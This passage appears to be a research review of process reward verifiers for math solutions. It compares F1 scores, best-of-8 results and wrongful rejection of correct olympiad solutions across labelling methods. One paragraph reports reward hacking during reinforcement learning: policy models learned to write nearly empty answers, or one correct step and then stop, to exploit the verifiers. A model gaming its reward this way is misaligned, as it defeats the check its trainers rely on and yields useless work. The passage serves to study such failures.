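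The trained verifier had an average F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same model and prompt scoring one solution at a time without training. This comparison fairly tests the method as a whole, but it does not separate the effect of joint scoring from that of training. The method does not use a weak completer, so it avoids that source of false zeros. It can still repeat the language model's own misjudgments, and nothing outside the model corrects them.

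Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a second verifier on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same solutions and starting model as for their unsupervised verifier. In best-of-8, the unsupervised verifier averaged 60.1% and the one trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. This is weak evidence that the two sets of labels are equally good, because all ten verifiers in the comparison, including the Qwen team's, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

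The two differed more clearly in reinforcement learning. When the twin supplied the rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B soon learned to write nearly empty answers, because the twin scored them highly. With the unsupervised verifier, it completed training and did slightly better than with an answer checker. A smaller Qwen math model scored about four points higher with the unsupervised verifier than with the answer checker. However, the general Qwen2.5-7B model learned to exploit the unsupervised verifier by writing one correct step and stopping.

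To find the cause, the researchers used supervised learning to train another verifier on labels generated by the unsupervised one. The exploit with empty answers did not return, so the difference seems to come from the labels rather than the training method. A verifier trained on human labels can therefore locate errors well but still be easy for a policy to exploit.

### Wrongful rejection on olympiad problems

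The table shows how the verifiers handle correct and flawed solutions in the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. All have 7 billion parameters except the unsupervised one, which has 14 billion.

| Training labels | Average F1, all four parts | Correct olympiad solutions passed | Olympiad errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 | 60.1% | 12.6% |
| The same, with reflection check | 44.3 | 61.2% | 22.5% |
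| The same, with reflection check and relabeling | 57.4 | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team, 860,000 examples) | 40.1 | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| SCAN, larger dataset | 59.1 | 47.8% | 44.2% |
| Unsupervised | 48.4 | 55% | 35% |
| 72-billion-parameter judge (Qwen team) | 46.5 | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Monte Carlo filtered by that judge (released Qwen model) | 73.5 | 85.5% | 55.7% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 87.3% | 35.7% |

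On these problems, the reflection check and relabeling nearly tripled the share of errors the verifier located but hardly changed the share of fully correct solutions it passed, even though Xie and colleagues designed relabeling mainly to deal with false negatives. Relabeling may still have led the verifier to reject fewer correct steps in flawed solutions, which would help explain why it located more errors.

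The verifier trained on SCAN's labels has a higher average F1 than the one trained on human labels, but it rejects more than half of the correct olympiad solutions, compared with 13% for the human-label verifier. This is consistent with SCAN's method, which cannot raise a label that is wrongly 0 and leaves hard questions out of training. A lower cut-off would pass more correct solutions but would probably also miss more errors.

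The verifiers that pass at least 85% of the correct solutions all learned from people or from a much larger judge. They also differ from the other verifiers in their data and starting points, so the table does not prove that a strong judge is necessary. A weak completer does not explain every wrongful rejection either, because the unsupervised verifier was trained without a completer and still rejects 45% of correct olympiad solutions. The most controlled comparison is still the Qwen team's, which compares the completer's labels with the judge's for the same 860,000 solutions.
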